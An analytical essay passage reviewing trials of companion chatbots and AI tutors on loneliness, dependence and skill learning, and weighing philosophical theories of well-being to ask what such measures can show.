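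Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discusses emotional matters. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but the harm they count is the pattern itself, which a person can fit without scoring worse on any measure of health.

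On those measures, warmth made almost no difference. The researchers combined scales of depression, anxiety and general well-being into a score for emotional health, and scales of loneliness and social connection into a score for social health. The warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and social health by 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. People felt a little better right after talking to a warm version, but that advantage shrank over the month.

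The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm or the policy conversations had done good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. The policy group ended 0.09 standard deviations better off than these people, and the emotional group about the same. This suggests that talking about emotions did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

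The researchers did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot for a month or just once, so the two groups may have differed from the start. This also weakens the abstract's broader claim that four weeks of use had no discernible benefit. The random assignment shows that warmth had no discernible benefit, but it can't show how a month of chatbot use compares with hardly any. The comparison between the two groups does address that question, and it found a small gain for people who talked about policy.

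### Trials with a group that used no chatbot

A trial can answer that question if some of its participants don't use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who completed the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health at the end.

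With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, several times larger than the differences in the two bigger trials. Its result makes a large effect on the average participant unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

After one week and again after two, Replika users had a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game players did, scoring about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. It is hard to say whether the stronger desire was good for them, because it might lead one person to call a friend and another to open the app again.

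The trial also gives reason for caution about asking users whether a chatbot has helped their social lives. The more humanlike people found Replika, the more they said it had improved their social interactions and relationships, with a correlation as high as 0.71 by the end. But people who found it more humanlike did not score higher on the social health scale. Either the scale missed an improvement, or people who saw Replika as a kind of person credited it with benefits it had not provided.

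*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews the field and cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, both within a session and over a week, because people felt heard. The companions relieved it more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, however, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

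The review also cites a six-week study in which college students who used a companion app designed for wellness improved in emotional and general well-being, compared with students not assigned the app. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no such comparison group. Still, students who know they were given a wellness app may expect to feel better and therefore report that they do, and the result may not apply to a companion designed for entertainment.

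### A year with Character.AI

Friendships may take longer than a month to fade. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. They also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

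At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, meaning that time with the chatbot replaces time with people. The associations are modest. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and one standard deviation less time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two suggests that one standard deviation more chatbot use would lower well-being by about 0.02 standard deviations through displacement.

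The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because all three figures come from the second survey. The results would look much the same if people had lost touch with their friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the first survey, but this can't account for later changes. Earlier chatbot use would be better evidence of a cause because it preceded the well-being measured in the second survey, but it had no significant direct association with that well-being once the analysis included current use. The 743 people who did not return for the second survey may include some who had stopped using the service and were doing well.

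### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they compare chatbots with different things. The study that found relief compared with YouTube does not contradict the one in which human peers did more good, since a chatbot may be better company than a video but worse than a person. Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with word games and found no difference.

Results also depend on when people are asked. Studies that ask people how they feel immediately after a conversation tend to find a benefit. Kirk and colleagues found one too, but it had shrunk by the end of the month, and scores on the longer-term scales had not improved. A brief improvement may still be worth having on a bad evening, but it is not evidence that the person will be less lonely next month.

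The studies also involve different people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the effects of AI companions vary with age, attachment style and pattern of use. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on ChatGPT, and those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. These results were exploratory, and neither prior chatbot use nor attachment tendency was randomly assigned. But if they are right, a survey of Character.AI users and a trial on the general public could reach different conclusions and both be correct.

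The two large trials measured different things, which may explain why their findings on personal conversations seem to contradict each other. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics became less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with conversations about policy. Fang's scale measured craving for the chatbot, whereas Kirk's reliance measure covered whether people wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who has talked about trouble with a flatmate has more advice to act on than someone who has debated UK policy. A higher reliance score may therefore show only that personal conversations were more practical. The results also differ because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time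 and started measuring dependence after a week.

The OpenAI and MIT trial and the UK trial also differ on warmth. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, dependence was lowest with the engaging voice, while in the UK trial warm versions produced more attachment than cold ones. The UK result is better evidence of the effect of warmth because participants in every condition used the same medium, whereas the engaging voice differed from text in both medium and manner. The UK researchers also did not have to adjust for how long participants talked.

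### What random assignment has established

A chatbot's manner can change how people feel about it within a month. In the UK trial, warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended and keener on future AI companionship than cold versions did. They also shifted people's view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Participants were randomly assigned to versions and nearly nine in ten finished, so these differences can be attributed to the chatbot's design. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, an engaging voice led people to talk for longer than text did, but so many people dropped out that the size of the difference is uncertain.

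For an average adult who talks to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, the same change in manner has little or no effect on emotional health over a month. That average is compatible with serious harm to a minority. If one person in twenty lost half a standard deviation of emotional health and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, well within the UK trial's margin of error. Phang and colleagues found that emotional use is concentrated among a minority of users, which makes this possibility more than theoretical.

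The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is strongest for periods of up to a week. It is still unknown whether months of use make people lonelier or make them lose friends, because the studies that link longer use to worse outcomes let people choose how long to talk. A company could find out by paying a random half of its heaviest users to cut down for several months, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media users for three weeks. It could then compare how lonely the two halves were and how often they saw their friends. The experiment would have to recruit people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which nobody averaged half an hour.

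## What each measure assumes about well-being

Suppose the company ran that experiment and found that users who cut down saw their friends more often but felt lonelier. It would know what heavy use does to people, but to decide whether heavy use is good for them, it would still have to judge how much loneliness matters compared with time spent with friends. Adding a third questionnaire would not settle this, because someone would have to decide how much that score mattered too.

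The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova argues in *Well-being and Philosophy of Science* that this problem affects the whole science of well-being. Researchers have to decide which states make up well-being and which measures indicate it, and she thinks any such definition is fundamentally normative. In the debate over how to measure a nation's well-being, for example, Daniel Kahneman and Richard Layard want to count positive and negative emotions, development economists look at objective quality of life, and others ask people how satisfied they are.

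### Six measures and three theories

The table shows what supporters of each of Parfit's three kinds of theory could conclude from the measures chatbot companies and researchers have used.

| Measure | Hedonist theories | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Weak evidence of pleasure, since people also keep doing things they do not enjoy | Evidence of what someone wanted at that moment, less so of what they want for their life | No value in itself; it depends what the time went on |
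| Rating | Evidence of a brief pleasure | Evidence that the reply gave them what they asked for, as far as they could tell | Evidence of approval, which a flattering falsehood can also win |
| Regret report | Unpleasant to feel; evidence of harm if the choice led to less pleasure overall | Evidence that the choice went against what they want now | Evidence of harm if what they regret is the loss of something on the list |
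| Mood | The nearest thing to a direct measure of benefit | Matters as far as people want to feel good | Usually one good among several |
| Loneliness | Bad for as long as it hurts | Bad if they want to be rid of it, or want company they lack | Bad as pain, and a sign that friendship may be missing |
| Social contact | Matters only for the pleasure or pain it brings | Matters if they want it | The nearest thing to a measure of friendship, though people can meet often without being friends |

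Even a hedonist needs better mood data than companies usually have. Psychologists collect it by experience sampling, using a beeper to prompt people to rate their emotions at intervals through the day. Alexandrova mentions a study using such ratings that found women in Texas did not much enjoy looking after their children. A hedonist would count those hours as poor, at least while they lasted. A mother who had always wanted children might reply that she did not have them for the enjoyment.

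Some philosophers add a fourth theory, that well-being is a person's own judgment of how their life is going overall. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure well-being, argues that this theory has the same implications as a desire theory about one's life as a whole, so it would fit in the middle column. It also points out that, under hedonism, people do not decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. On the hedonist's view, someone who would rather write a good novel than enjoy writing a bad one is mistaken about what would benefit them. A company that tracked only its users' moods would therefore be making a value judgment, even if it thought it was avoiding one, because it would be overruling every user who cares more about something else.

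### Less lonely, with fewer friends around

Take a woman who used to see friends on three evenings a week and spent the other four alone and lonely. After a month with a chatbot, she sees friends on one evening, talks to the chatbot on the other six, and seldom feels lonely. (In the trial that Phang and colleagues report, the averages moved slightly in both of these directions, though that does not tell us how many individuals changed in both ways.)

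A hedonist would add up how pleasant her evenings are. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 6, an evening with the chatbot 5 and an evening alone 2. Her old week, with three evenings with friends and four alone, was worth 3 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 26. Her new week, with one evening with friends and six with the chatbot, is worth 6 + 6 × 5 = 36, so the hedonist would say the change has been good for her. If her friends later stop inviting her and the chatbot becomes dull, so that all seven evenings are worth 3, the total falls to 21 and the hedonist would say the change has been bad for her. Better data would help here, because the hedonist doesn't know how she will feel.

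For a desire theorist, how well she is doing depends on what she wanted. She has succeeded if she wanted to stop feeling lonely, but if she wanted close friends, she is further from having them than she was a month ago and has lost the discomfort that used to make her call people. She may also not know that her friends have begun to make plans without her, which matters to desire theorists who count only informed desires.

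An objective-list theorist whose list includes friendship would say that the woman has lost something good. Most would also count the relief from loneliness as a gain, so their verdict depends on how they weigh the two and on what the two lost evenings were like. Three evenings a week with people who bored her may have involved little friendship. Some would also ask whether the chatbot could itself be a friend. If friends have to care about each other, that depends on whether the chatbot can care about her, which her scores don't measure.

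Suppose the company knew a user's mood in each minute of the next ten years, everything she wants and everyone she meets, and had the same record for the life she would have led without the chatbot. If the records show that with the chatbot she is happier, has more of what she wants and has fewer friends, the hedonist and the desire theorist will say that she is better off. The objective list theorist may accept all the same facts and say that she is worse off because she has fewer friends.

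Researchers could look for a link between friendship and something everyone agrees is good, such as a longer life. Finding one would give a hedonist a reason to care about her friends, but only as a means. An objective list theorist thinks friendship is good even without such effects.

Measures of well-being can also conflict when they are used to evaluate conventional policies. Alexandrova cites a randomized trial in Britain that gave poor single mothers job training and extra income. Their earning power and professional expectations rose, but their subjective well-being fell. Random assignment is about as good a way as any to show that the programme caused these changes, but it doesn't settle whether the programme was good for the mothers, and neither would a larger trial with the same questionnaire.

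### Scales that contain a verdict

A high loneliness score describes how someone feels, but calling their use of a chatbot "problematic" judges that something is wrong with it. One of the classifiers Phang and colleagues ran on conversations looked for "potentially compulsive or unhealthy interaction patterns". A classifier can look for compulsion without any theory of the good life, for example by finding users who say they have tried and failed to stop. But deciding that a pattern is unhealthy when nobody is complaining of it requires a standard of health.

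Philosophers call ideas like these thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, discuss how the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to separate the two. Nagel thought that a scientist could report that an animal is anaemic by an agreed definition without expressing any view about whether anaemia is bad. Similarly, a researcher could report that a user scored 3 on a dependence scale without judging whether that score is good or bad. But when Phang and colleagues compare people with equal usage, they count the lower dependence of those who used voice as a sign of better emotional well-being.

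Treating a high score on a scale of need and separation distress as a bad sign assumes that a chatbot is the wrong sort of thing to be attached to. Many happily married people would score high if the questions were about their spouse instead of a chatbot, and few researchers would conclude that their well-being was poor.

There are at least two reasons to think that attachment to a chatbot is bad for the user. The first is that a company can change or withdraw the chatbot at any time, as some users found when GPT-4o stopped being the default, so the attachment is likely to end in distress. A hedonist can accept this reason, and data on what happens to users when models change would help test it. The second is a perfectionist judgment that the attachment would be a poor one even if it lasted happily for life, because a chatbot can't return anyone's affection. The dependence score is the same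 whichever of these reasons, if either, a researcher accepts.

Companies could reduce the problem by publishing the answers to each question separately. Nearly everyone will agree that it is bad to lose sleep because of something one wants to stop doing. People agree much less about whether it is bad to miss a chatbot over a weekend, and averaging the two answers hides the difference.

### Content with little

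The woman in the example may be perfectly content. An old worry about relying on contentment is that people can be satisfied because they have come to expect little.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's wants have adjusted to what he can get by a process he did not choose and isn't aware of. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

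The economist Amartya Sen saw that adaptation could distort surveys. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that how people feel about their situation can be a poor guide to how they are doing. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a poor part of southern India who had not thought of their condition as unjust, or even unusual, until a government programme encouraged them to. She proposes judging how people are doing by ten capabilities, things a person should be able to do or be, including affiliation with other people.

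Contentment with a chatbot could be adaptive in this sense. Someone who is shy, housebound, or new to a town where they know nobody may give up on making friends and then find that a chatbot is all the company they want. They would report little loneliness and no regret. Using the chatbot might also cause some of the adaptation, since a person who gets used to a companion with no needs or moods of its own may come to find people too much trouble.

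But an observer can make this charge against any contentment they dislike. Someone can tell a hermit or a childless couple that they only think they are happy, and dismiss any answer as the same mistake. Many disabled people have heard something similar about their satisfaction with their lives. People also don't adapt to everything. Alexandrova reports that divorce, serious disability and unemployment are very hard to get over, so a person's claim to be content is some evidence that nothing comparable is wrong.

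Elster answers this reply by looking at how a preference came about. If a person is free to do something and free not to do it, and knows this, necessity has not shaped their wish to do it. He also thinks that a preference that comes from resignation tends to reverse when circumstances do, while one that comes from learning does not. A company or a charity could test this by offering some contented chatbot users an easy way to meet people, such as a place in a local choir and a lift to rehearsals. If many of them joined, stayed and used the chatbot less, their earlier contentment was probably resignation. If they soon quit and returned to the chatbot, resignation would look less likely, though shyness could produce the same result.

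Even a preference that counts as adaptive may be harmless. Most adults who once hoped to play professional football stopped wanting to because they could not, and nobody thinks they need help. To explain why giving up on friendship is worse, one has to say that friendship matters more than football, as Nussbaum's list implies. The idea of adaptive preferences cannot show that friendship belongs on the list, but it gives someone who already believes that a reason to discount the testimony of people who say they manage without friends. Nussbaum's position is less intrusive than it may seem, because her list is of capabilities. A user who could have friends and prefers the chatbot has the capability, while a user who has nobody to call lacks it, however content they are.

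### What an ideal adviser would want

Desire theorists can deal with contentment that rests on ignorance by asking what the person would want if they knew better. In the best-known version, which Peter Railton gave in 1986, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want in their actual situation.

*Moral Realism* gives the example of a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. The adviser in this theory has the same underlying character as Lonnie, so the standard isn't imposed from outside. If the woman with the chatbot were solitary by nature, her adviser might be glad that she no longer saw people just out of habit.

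It is easy to say what Lonnie's adviser needs to know, but *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (David Sobel, 1994) argues that this is harder when the choice is between whole lives. A person can fully appreciate some lives only by living them, and living one may make it impossible to appreciate another. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish life led by someone with no idea of the alternatives, which an adviser who knows them all cannot experience in the same way. If the adviser instead lives each life in turn and forgets it before starting the next, they must remember them all at once at the end, and it is unclear whose tastes they would then use to compare them.

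The woman's adviser faces a mild form of this problem. They must know what it is like to have confided in a chatbot every night for two years, and also what an ordinary evening with old friends is like for someone who has never had a companion that is always available and never bored. Perhaps nobody can keep both experiences in mind without one distorting their sense of the other.

### Reflection in Anthropic's constitution

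At least one developer, Anthropic, has adopted a test of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, states: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it, and adds that the case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities.

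The sentence is about which forms of reliance are acceptable, and doesn't claim that endorsement makes reliance good for someone. An ideal-adviser theorist would make that claim, but a list theorist could also accept the rule if they think people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. The document also leaves open how much the person should know when they reflect, and whether they reflect before or after they come to rely on Claude.

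The surrounding sentences use other standards. Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's "genuine interest", and it may sometimes infer that dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on it for emotional support, it should give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This example doesn't depend on whether the person has endorsed having other sources. Anthropic also wants people to leave "feeling better off", which is close to a measure of mood.

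In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues recognize the danger of Claude "imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals", so they have it draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, which holds that fostering isolation is corrosive and encouraging genuine connection is a form of care. This is a short objective list, taken from common opinion instead of from a philosopher. The list and the reflection test will agree for most users, but they conflict for a contented recluse who has thought it over and wants nobody but Claude. Askell and colleagues do not say which should prevail, although Mill would have allowed Claude to show concern, since that is a mild response.

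### Estimating endorsement

None of the data companies routinely collect shows what people would endorse on reflection, though regret reports come closer than session length or thumbs-up ratings. The daily limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment come even closer in one respect, because people had to set them a day ahead.

A company could also help users reflect better on their use. For example, it could show a user that they spent 40 hours with the chatbot last month, mostly after eleven at night, and ask whether they want next month to be the same. People often misjudge their own behaviour, and this record would correct those mistakes, but it could not show the user what those evenings would have been like without the chatbot.

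A company could ask new users to spend three months with a companion chatbot and three months without it, in a randomly assigned order, so that they have experienced both when they say which they want to keep. If 60% choose the chatbot in both groups, the order made no difference, and the answers look considered. If 75% of those who had the chatbot last choose it, but only 35% of those who had it first, many people are endorsing whatever they have got used to. The second result would be a practical version of Sobel's objection, because the company would have no single answer to estimate.

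Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, finds a related difficulty in designing AI advisers that help people live by their own values. An adviser that holds users to the values they started with would treat every change of mind as a lapse, but one that follows their values as they change might go along with lapses. Users' aspirations are no more reliable a guide, because they can be vague, unrealistic or contradictory. Lang recommends that the adviser reason together with the user and point out where their stated values, aspirations and behaviour disagree. A chatbot could remind someone that in January they wanted to see more of their brother, and ask whether they still do. Asking seems better than guessing, but a company that wants to know whether its chatbot has changed someone's values would be relying on that same chatbot to ask the questions.

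A person can also endorse everything they do and still lack what they want. In the framework Sharma and colleagues use, someone who values deep friendships, sees their situation accurately and acts on their values counts as empowered, even if they live where such friendships are hard to maintain. It is meant to exclude that misfortune, but a company that used the framework to measure benefit would miss a kind of loss that both desire theorists and list theorists recognise.

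### Letting users say what matters

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius think a government's well-being policy should promote what the people it is meant to benefit see as good for them, which would be pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian. They think a policy that assumed any particular theory of well-being would fail to respect persons. They call their position pragmatic subjectivism.

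Haybron and Tiberius appeal to people's values, which they distinguish from mere preferences. A man may prefer another hour with a chatbot tonight and still think that being a good father makes his life worthwhile. A company that followed their approach would have to ask its users what they think a good life involves and choose its measures accordingly. Fewer evenings with friends would count as a loss for a user who values time with other people, even if their mood improved, but as a gain for a user who values solitude and finds most socializing a strain. A single average across all users would combine these two results and describe neither user accurately.

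The proposal may suit a company better than a government, because a chatbot can treat each user differently. But a company that says it is promoting well-being must still assume that people's values are at least good evidence of what benefits them. A hedonist would deny this about anyone who values suffering for their art. The company could say only that it is respecting people, but then it would no longer be claiming to benefit them. People's values can also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has given up on friendship may sincerely leave it off their list.

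Alexandrova starts from the needs of people who measure well-being. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, she calls the main philosophical theories "pretty much unusable in practice" because they are too abstract to guide a scientist writing a questionnaire. In *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?*, she compares them to theoretical physics and says well-being research has no equivalent of materials science. She wants what she calls mid-level theories, each for a particular kind of person in particular circumstances, such as a theory of child well-being.

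Alexandrova also thinks the right standard depends partly on who is asking. If a cyclist falls off and a stranger asks whether she is all right, she can truthfully say yes even if her marriage is failing. The same answer to her sister might be false. According to a review of Alexandrova's book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the standard should reflect how much the person asking can do for the person being asked about. On this view, the maker of a spreadsheet assistant needs to check little more than whether the formulas work. A company whose chatbot someone talks to every evening has much more influence over how that person's life goes, and it would be odd to ask only whether they enjoyed the conversation.

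In *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, Gavran Miloš (2026) argues against Alexandrova's pluralist view that the meaning of well-being should vary in this way, and defends a single framework based on capabilities, the approach that Sen and Nussbaum developed. A single framework makes it easier to compare products, and harder for a company to pick whichever standard its product meets. But someone still has to decide which capabilities count, and Alexandrova and Fabian note that critics have faulted Nussbaum for drawing up her list without consulting the people it concerns.

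They propose that researchers develop measures together with the people whose lives the research may affect. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to define what "thriving" should mean for its work. They think that letting people answer a life-satisfaction question by their own standards doesn't make the measure democratic, since nobody asked those people whether the question was a good one. A chatbot company could invite its heaviest users to help decide which questions belong on a dependence scale. Those users might well remove the question about missing the chatbot, while their partners and children, who are also affected, might want to keep it.

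## Whether the data can support a perfectionist judgment

A company that lets users help choose its measures can leave perfectionist judgments to them. A more confident company might make one itself. It might say that people are better off spending their evenings with friends than with its chatbot, even if they prefer the chatbot, and cite its data in support. A sceptic could reply that no data of this sort would help:

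1. The data record what people choose, what they approve of and how they feel.
2. Perfectionist goods are not good because people choose them, approve of them or enjoy them.
3. Facts about choice, approval and feeling are evidence that something is good only if it is good because of them.
4. So the data cannot show that anything is a perfectionist good.

Premise 2 is what perfectionists believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also deny that such things are good because people would desire them under suitable conditions, and they hold that these things need not be pleasant or lead to anything pleasant.

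The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 3, which is easy to leave out. A dog's barking is evidence that someone is at the door, even though it doesn't make that true. Similarly, people's approval might be evidence of something that would be good even if they didn't approve of it. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, because researchers can measure what people are able to do as well as what they like.

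### Measuring what promotes a good

The argument concerns basic judgments, such as that friendship is good. A company would mostly act on judgments that combine a basic judgment with a factual claim. Suppose someone thinks students are better off with a chatbot that gives hints rather than answers, even if they prefer answers. This is a perfectionist judgment if the reason is that being able to work things out is good in itself. But it also relies on the factual claim that students who get hints get better at working things out than students who get answers, and data can support or refute that.

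A company's logs can seldom support a perfectionist judgment. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show which tasks people bring to an AI system and what it produces, but not whether people are getting better at doing those tasks alone. Researchers have studied this by letting people practise with AI and then testing them without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind with nearly 1,000 high school students. A preprint of the same study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. In each of four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students worked through practice problems, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem resembled one of the practice problems. Each student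 was in one of three groups, chosen at random. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used a version that was given the solutions and common student mistakes, and told to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books, and students with the hint-giving chatbot scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the students who had practised with books, which is about 5 points below the latter's average of 32 out of 100. The students who had received hints did about as well as those with books, and the margin of error rules out a loss of much more than 3 points. Students most often asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Even so, Bastani and colleagues think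 its users did worse mainly because they used it as a crutch, not because its mistakes misled them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller trial with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. The group with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

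The size of these effects can depend on small decisions about whom to include. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which people worked through twelve fraction problems and then did three more unaided. Some people had an AI assistant, already supplied with the answers, for the first twelve. They solved 57% of the last three, and everyone else solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test with the assistant's help. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened everyone beforehand without AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The assistant's users had also skipped more of the final problems in the original experiment, 20% against 11%, but in the repeat the figures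 were 10% and 7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI, and 5.1 points higher a week later. The students with AI had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information.

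The results may differ because of who does the thinking. In the programming trial, the seven people who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. But these people chose how to use the assistant, and perhaps the keener learners chose to ask conceptual questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same difficulty. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone, but people who find puzzles hard are more likely to request help. Fan notes that some trials have randomly assigned the kind of help an AI system offers, but none has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do themselves.

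Most of these trials also measured learning within an hour or a week. Larger datasets cover years but are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses the records of 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those who showed signs of relying on AI when practising improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite student competitions. Perhaps the elite students used AI to practise more effectively, or perhaps the competitions admitted only students whose skills had not suffered from using it.

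### Whether people notice what they have learned

If users could tell how much they were learning, a company could ask them instead of testing them. Three of the trials allow a comparison between how much people thought they had learned and what they could do.

| Trial | Unaided test after using AI, compared with no AI | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 17% lower | They had not done worse or learned less |
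| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving chatbot | About the same | They had done better |
| Shen and Tamkin | 4.15 points lower out of 27 | People without AI reported learning more |
| Contractor and Reyes | 6.7 percentage points higher | AI had helped by about as much as it really had |

Only the students in Turkey were clearly wrong. Their teachers may have made the opposite mistake. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that teachers tended to worry too much and to dismiss the advantages of AI.

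The students may have made this mistake because practice that feels difficult often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly, a pattern Fan takes from research on learning. A student who gets the practice problems right with a chatbot's help may take this as a sign of progress. But the programmers who worked without AI found their task harder than the others did and still reported learning more, so people do not always confuse ease with learning. Since the error appears in one setting and not in another, a company could not correct its users' answers by a fixed amount and would have to test some of the users.

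Ordinary scores may not be enough to support a perfectionist judgment. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. The study is a working paper and, as FutureEd notes, has not yet been peer reviewed. If it is right, a company that saw only the unsupervised work would have concluded that its students were improving.

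### What a test score leaves open

None of these trials shows that it is good to be able to add fractions. The researchers mostly give practical reasons for caring about skill. Shen and Tamkin, for example, want programmers to understand code so that they can catch an AI system's mistakes. A hedonist can accept that reason, because faulty software makes people unhappy.

If AI systems never made mistakes and were always available, nobody would need to check their code, so the practical reason for understanding programming would be gone. Someone who still thought it was better for people to understand programming would be making a perfectionist judgment, because they would value the understanding for its own sake. The quiz scores would be the same in that world as in this one, so they are not evidence for or against that judgment.

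The scores also don't show which skills matter. Sharma and colleagues, whose work on disempowerment supplied the evidence about regret, give the example of someone who gains GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. They do not count this as disempowering, because people can see the world accurately and live by their own values without that skill. A perfectionist who thinks that achieving difficult things is part of a good life might still regret the loss. The two sides could agree on how many people have lost the skill and still disagree about whether it matters.

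Data can sometimes make it unnecessary to choose between values. Students who used the hint-giving chatbot did better than those who used the ordinary one, both in practice and when they later worked alone. The hint-giving chatbot had advantages that a general assistant lacks, since teachers had supplied the solutions in advance, and its users did no better on the exam than students who used books. Still, a company that had both versions could prefer the one that gave hints without deciding how much independent ability is worth.

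Data can also count against a perfectionist's conclusion. Someone who thinks friendship is good might oppose chatbots because they expect people who confide in machines to become worse at talking to each other. Fan cites a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The trial tested coaching, not companionship, so it does little to weaken the case against companion chatbots. But it gives people who value friendship a reason to want more chatbots of this kind, and anyone who opposed all such uses of AI for the sake of friendship would need to account for the result.

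The data therefore support a perfectionist judgment only for someone who already accepts its premise about what is good. A company that accepts that friendship or understanding is good can learn from the data how its product affects users' friendships or understanding. More test results could not persuade a user who denied that these things are good.

### Mill's competent judges

To support the value premise itself, a company would have to reject the claim that choices are evidence only of goods that depend on choice. The best-known attempt to treat people's preferences as evidence of value is in the second chapter of Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill was a hedonist, but he thought pleasures differed in quality as well as amount. He proposed finding out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they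 feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality. If they disagree, the majority decides.

Mill counts people as qualified to judge between two pleasures only if they have experienced both and are equally able to appreciate and enjoy them. He thought that the capacity for nobler feelings was easily lost, and that people who settled for lower pleasures had often lost access to the higher ones or the ability to enjoy them, in which case their choice would not count.

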